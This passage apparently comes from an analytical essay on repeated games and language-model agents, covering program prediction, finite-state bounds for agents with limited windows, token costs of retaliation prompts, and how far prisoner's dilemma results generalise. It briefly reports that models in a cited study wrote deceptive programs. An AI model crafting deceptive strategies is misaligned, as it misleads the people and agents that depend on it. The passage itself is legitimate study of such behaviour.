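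Language models might get around this by judging what unfamiliar code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs for such games and tested how well the models could predict and classify other programs. The models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's strategies.

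The method works for programs that models write, like those of Willis and colleagues, but less directly for a model that chooses each move itself, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. Each side also needs proof that the code it read is the code the other will run.

### Do results about small machines apply to language models?

A language model is not a two-state machine. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, note that standard automata work only at the level of behaviour, while people predict what others will do and carry general cooperative strategies from one game to another. Payne and Alloui-Cros found similar reasoning in the explanations that language models gave for their moves. About three-quarters of these explanations referred to the opponent's likely behaviour.

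Formally, the objection fails for an agent with a limited window. If the agent sees only the last ten rounds and always gives the same reply to the same prompt, it is a finite machine with at most 2^19 = 524,288 states once the window is full. If it picks its replies partly at random, it is a machine with random moves. The bound on the number of states is too large to be informative by itself. In practice, though, an opponent's payoff depends only on the moves, so a small machine that predicts them is good enough for analysing one game under one prompt. The objection still holds for new games or new prompts.

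Another objection is that running an agent incurs costs for tokens and waiting time, not for states. The state-cost results depend on a charge for keeping a response available even when it goes unused. A prompt instruction about how to answer a defection carries such a charge, because the model processes it before every move. If the instruction takes 50 tokens and a million tokens cost $2, it adds a hundredth of a cent per move. If a point is worth one cent, λ is 0.01, which is far too low to rule out cooperation but still enough to reward deleting the instruction. Extra reasoning that occurs only after a defection costs nothing while both sides cooperate, much like the charge for changing states in Ho's simulations, which did not harm cooperation. A developer can therefore protect retaliation by making its cost arise only when the agent retaliates.

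Real tasks also have more than two moves. Moore machines can handle any finite list of moves, and many of the theorems cover other games, but these theorems assume that each side can tell which move the other made. In a negotiation, a late reply or a vague promise may or may not be a defection, so misreadings are probably much more common than in these experiments. Evidence from other games is also mixed. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that models did particularly well in the prisoner's dilemma family and less well in some other repeated games. In Affonso's data, models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less in bargaining games, so a tournament of this kind cannot show that an agent will negotiate fairly.
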